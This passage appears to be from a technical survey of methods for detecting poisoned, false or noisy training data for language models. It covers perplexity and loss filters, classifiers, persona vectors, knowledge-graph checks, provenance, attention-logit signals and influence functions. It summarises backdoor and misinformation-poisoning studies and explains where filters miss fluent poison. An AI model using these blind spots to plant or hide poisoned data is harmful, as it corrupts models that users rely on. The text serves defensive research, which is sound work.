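A perplexity filter runs an existing language model over each document and removes text that the model predicts badly. It works well on random noise and heavily damaged pages, which are hard to predict, but fluent bad text can be easier to predict than good text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested the method on biased answers that a supplier might slip into fine-tuning data. The biased answers were easier to predict, with an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless answers in the same dataset. A filter that removed the least predictable text would mostly have discarded harmless answers.

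A loss filter briefly trains a model on the suspect dataset, then removes the examples that the model still predicts badly, which are those with the highest loss. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* on a backdoor that made a model treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They added 100 mislabelled examples to roughly 5,000 ordinary ones. After two passes through the data, removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss eliminated half of the poisoned ones, but about five in six of the removed examples were harmless.

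A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset rated 92.8% of negative texts about Bond as positive. Retraining without the removed examples reduced that share to 35.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary validation data by 3%.

The result depended heavily on how long the scoring model had trained.

| Training of the scoring model | Share of the dataset to remove to catch half the poison |
|---|---|
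| None | 22.4% |
| Two passes | 6.3% |
| Six passes | 53.2% |

After six passes over the dataset, the filter was no better than removing examples at random, which would catch half the poison by discarding half the data. By then the model had learned the poisoned examples too. Before any training on the dataset, it predicted almost every example badly, so poor predictions did not distinguish the poisoned ones. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison has no direct way to find the best time between these two points to run the filter.

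The filter also relied on the poisoned labels being wrong in ways that gave them a high loss. Accurate statements about unfamiliar subjects can have a high loss too, so a loss filter would probably remove some of the text a model could learn the most from.

### Content classifiers

Developers also use classifiers, programs that score each document for quality or harm. These can work well on crude poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers computed training samples that would plant a hidden behaviour but did not try to make them look natural. An Nvidia quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

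Quality scores depend partly on style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) examined the classifier used to select pages for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Changing only the style would have reversed the classifier's decision on about 7% of the documents evaluated, admitting text it would otherwise have excluded. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a page's claims are correct.

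Safety classifiers are designed to detect harmful content, and a false fact isn't necessarily harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* screened the question-and-answer sets it had used to teach models false versions of recent events and other facts. The researchers ran 400 answers from each set through Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and asked GPT-4o to score the same answers for harm. For comparison, they also screened good and bad advice.

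| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (the most-flagged set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Most of the false-fact sets had no flagged answers, although some made models misaligned. Llama Guard flagged nearly half of the prudent financial advice, apparently because of the topic, so its score for risky advice overstates how well it recognises harm.

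The researchers also trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell the instructed version of each false fact from the usually less harmful immersive version. It was right 89.3% of the time on facts it had trained on, but only 59.6% on a new fact, where guessing would give 50%. It had learned wording tied to particular facts and no general marker of the more harmful version.

### Reading the data through a model

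The same researchers tested persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity associated with traits such as dishonesty. This method uses that activity instead of the text alone. Before any fine-tuning, they ran each dataset through the original model and measured how far its activity moved along eight of these directions.

Both false versions scored higher than matched true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method detected the falsehood that the safety classifiers had missed. However, it gave the two false versions similar scores, even though the instructed version caused more misalignment. In a closer comparison, the only consistent difference was that the instructed version scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts tested. This may only be because the researchers produced that version by telling a model to assert the claim without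 qualification.

Persona vectors also gave no single cut-off score for bad data. Within each of four subjects, from mathematics to sport, the dishonesty score generally rose as the answers became more wrong. But across all 20 datasets, that score had almost no correlation with the misalignment that followed (0.05). Scores for overconfidence and machiavellianism correlated more strongly with it, at 0.55 and 0.78.

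A developer would also find it harder to detect false data in ordinary web text. The clearest results came from comparing each false dataset with a true one written in the same way, and web pages do not come with matched true versions.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "dry cough" linked to "bronchiectasis" as a symptom. Software can extract the claims from a text and check whether the graph supports them, which a quality filter does not do.

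Alber and colleagues, who had poisoned medical training data in their experiment, used such a graph to screen the models' answers. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful answers. Its precision was 81.3%, meaning that this share of the flagged answers really was harmful. The review also gives an F1 score, which combines the two, of 85.7%. These figures do not quite fit together:

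F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 86.3%

An F1 score of 85.7% would need a precision of about 80.3%. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result.

The screen checked answers from finished models, and its accuracy on training documents could be very different. Precision depends on how common the bad text is. If half of the answers in the test were harmful, a precision of 81.3% would mean that the screen flagged about 21% of the harmless answers. In a corpus where 1% of passages are harmful, a screen with the same error rates would flag about 22% of all passages, and only about one in 24 of those would be harmful.

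Finding the exact claim that is wrong is even harder. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, a system built on a graph with 3.4 million medical concepts and 23 million relationships. For each claim in an answer, FAITH finds the shortest path in the graph between the claim's two concepts, then scores the claim by how well the links along that path match it.

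Twenty British clinicians rated answers to medical questions and marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed one. FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, much more strongly than did measures that compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. When the researchers used FAITH to pick out the claims the clinicians had marked, its precision was 65% and its recall 59%. The marked claim was among the five that scored lowest in 83.6% of the answers, so FAITH could narrow down what a human needs to check.

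FAITH cannot assess claims about things missing from the graph, so it leaves them out of the score. A developer using such a system on training data would have to either keep these claims, which could let in falsehoods about obscure or recent subjects, or remove them, which would discard new knowledge. FAITH also performed worse when the researchers deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added false links. Medicine has unusually large reference databases, so the method would probably cover less in most other fields.

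### Provenance records

Developers can use provenance records to decide which text to check more closely, although the records cannot show that a claim is false. In the medical dataset that Alber and colleagues examined, about 27.4% of the medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources. A developer could check text from those sources against a knowledge graph first.

A record of training data that lists only the source website is often too coarse. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that public discussion areas let outsiders add text to other people's pages, so a carefully edited site may still carry comments that no editor has checked. A more useful record would separate comments from the main text and keep their dates and any account names.

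Developers could use HALFLIFE, the paper's method for estimating how many planted comments reach a corpus, to estimate how much outside text reaches their own corpus. It would not identify which comments are honest mistakes.

### Signs of noise during training

During training, a developer can look inside the model for signs that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues made training diverge by scattering random tokens through the data, and they found measurements that distinguish this failure from divergence caused by too high a learning rate.

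The main measurement comes from the attention layers, where the model calculates a number called an attention logit for each pair of tokens and converts these numbers into weights that add up to 100%. Two earlier tokens with logits of 2 and 1 receive weights of 73% and 27%. With logits of 20 and 10, the first receives more than 99.99%. Very large logits therefore make the model put nearly all the weight on a single token, which can destabilize training.

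Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit after 1,000 training steps, when the earliest failures began. They compared models trained on noisy text with models trained on clean text at higher learning rates, with settings chosen so that training failed about equally often in both groups.

| Measurement | Failure caused by noise | Failure caused by the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit above which failures occurred | About 1,800 | About 4,000 |
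| Overall size of the parameters | Smaller, and did not grow with more noise | Larger, and grew with the learning rate |

The largest logits in noisy runs never reached 4,000, even when every run failed. A failed run whose largest logit was between 1,800 and 4,000 therefore probably had a data problem. These thresholds held for models with 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

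Above the threshold, at least one of 20 runs with the same settings failed, but others could remain stable, so the thresholds cannot show whether a particular run will fail. They also depend on the training schedule, so a developer would need to recalibrate the test for each new set-up. Earlier researchers, for example, had put the threshold for high learning rates at 10,000 after 2,000 steps. QK-layernorm, which prevented the failures, also greatly reduced the logits, so this warning would probably not appear in a model that uses it.

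These measurements detect noise but not whether someone added it deliberately, because a broken program and an attacker could scatter the same tokens through the same documents. A fluent page with a wrong date has the form of ordinary text, so there is also no reason to expect it to leave the same signs as random tokens.

Some poison may be detectable in a model's parameters after fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that poisoned examples noticeably shifted a model's parameters while hardly lowering its scores on medical benchmarks, and proposed using this shift as a possible way to detect poisoning. A developer would still need to know how much the parameters normally shift, since harmless but unusual data could also move them.

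### Why a stable average can hide damage

The simplest check on a finished model is to compare its score on a standard benchmark with the previous version's, but this can miss a change to a few facts. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 questions, so a model that got 20 more of them wrong after an update would score only 0.14 percentage points lower.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and blame false data for a lower score, because training on new text can lower the score even if the text is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) separated the effect of falsehood from the effect of training by comparing matched copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained one copy on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and the other on true statements in the same positions and wording. They ran a separate comparison with a fact about the spleen.

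| Subject of the statements | Change in MMLU score from the original model | Change from the model trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −4.39 points | −0.31 points |
| The spleen | −8.01 points | −0.21 points |

Nearly all of the decline came from the further training. For the capitals, the uncertainty range for the last figure ran from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24, so the false statements had no clear effect on the average. Without the matched copy, a developer might have blamed the false statements for the whole 4.39-point decline.

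Scores on individual subjects can change a lot while the average barely moves. The model trained on false capitals scored 0.46 points higher overall than a version that had only instruction training, but 16 points lower on a section called Global Facts and 15 points lower on abstract algebra. The two models had different kinds of training, so these results do not prove that the false statements caused the losses.

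A more sensitive test is to check known facts that were not in the new data, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and to compare the results for each subject with those of a matched model trained on clean text. The test can find a planted falsehood only if it includes questions about the subject of that falsehood.

### Tracking answers and their consequences

Even a test on the right fact can miss damage if it records only whether the model passed. Tian and Rizoiu studied this with a game called Guess the Capital, in which a simple program has to pick a given country's capital from eight cards, each naming a city. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a particular group of four cities, then chooses the card that best fits the answers. The program never changes, so differences between games on the same cards come from the model's answers.

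Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with matched models trained on true statements. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so the false statements also led it to choose cities other than the true and false capitals.

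A pass-or-fail test can also miss damage that changes a model's choices. With half as many false statements, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so the test would have passed those facts. But the same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games in the other model.

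For the facts that still passed in the smaller model, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, where zero means that the two answers score equally. A developer who recorded this lead throughout training could see it shrinking before the answer changed. Churina and colleagues, who recorded only which answer was ahead, saw sudden switches.

Real misinformation can leave a false impression even after the false detail is gone. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers compared this model with copies trained on corrected posts or neutral text.

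The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings, mostly without mentioning arson. Training on the misleading posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after neutral training. These claims often omitted the number 183. In another experiment, the misleading wording led to claims about arrests even when the training posts gave the correct figure of 24. A test that asked only for the number could therefore pass a model that still produces the false story.

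### Tracing wrong answers to documents

Once a developer has found a wrong answer, influence functions can help to find the training documents behind it. They estimate how a model's loss on a chosen test example would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

change in loss ≈ −(gradient of the test example) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training document)

A gradient describes how the loss on an example changes with each parameter. H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes around the model's current parameters. H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Influence functions trace a model's wrong answer back to its training data, so they cannot filter that data before the model is trained.

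Detection methods have worked fairly well on small, deliberately poisoned datasets. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes models that had learned to write negative summaries of positive documents. The researchers ranked the training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents. The top 20% contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples, and the top 10% contained 71% to 73%. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters.

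Such a ranking still leaves many harmless examples to examine. If 500 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the top 20% would contain about 440 of them and 1,560 harmless ones. The top 10% would contain about 360 poisoned and 640 harmless examples.

The results were weaker for biased instructions about named subjects. *f-INE* (2025) presents a method that allows for chance differences between training runs. The method placed more than 60% of the poisoned instructions about Joe Biden in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method and the 20% expected from random ranking. The researchers already knew which subject to test, but a developer investigating an unexplained fault might not.

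A document can rank as highly influential without containing the error. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three approximations of influence in small GPT-2-type models by retraining the models on controlled parts of the data. The documents ranked as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact being tested. How many were relevant, and in what way, differed between the grammar tests and the fact tests. A developer would need to read the documents, and ideally retrain without them, before concluding that they caused a wrong answer.

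### The traces of noise, careless sources and an attack

Suppose a developer updates a model on 10 million new web pages, and the model then gives wrong answers about when a small museum opened. The true year is 1887. There are three possible histories:

- **Accidental noise.** Faulty scanning software misread letters and digits in 3,000 pages of a local archive, including most of the pages about the museum.
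- **Careless sources.** A travel website printed 1897 by mistake, and 300 other sites copied it.
- **A coordinated attack.** One group posted 300 comments giving the year as 1897 on unrelated websites.

The table shows the traces that the developer could expect, judging by how each method works.

| Method | Accidental noise | Careless sources | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Flags the worst pages | Finds nothing unusual | Finds nothing unusual |
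| Safety classifier | Finds nothing unusual | Finds nothing unusual | Finds nothing unusual |
| Trusted list of dates | Many different errors, on many subjects | The same error on every page | The same error in every comment |
| Provenance records | One archive and one scanning process | Many sites, with links or shared wording leading to the travel website | Comments from a few accounts, or within a short period |
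| Attention logits during training | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Preference for the true year | Weaker, but no single wrong year stands out | 1897 may overtake 1887 | 1897 may overtake 1887 |
| Influence functions | Point towards the archive | Point towards the travel articles | Point towards the comments |

The attention logits would stay normal in all three cases because even the damaged archive makes up only 0.03% of the new pages. The scanning fault would be the easiest to recognise, since it would produce different wrong years and affect many subjects besides the museum. The developer could confirm it by comparing a few pages with the original scans.

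The copied mistake and the attack would produce almost the same results under any method that examines only the claim or its effect on the model. Provenance would be the main way to tell them apart, but it could mislead, because a popular article could prompt many of the travel website's readers to repeat the site's mistake in comments elsewhere on the same day. The dates of the comments would help, because anyone who wrote 1897 before the travel website published it must have got the year from somewhere else.
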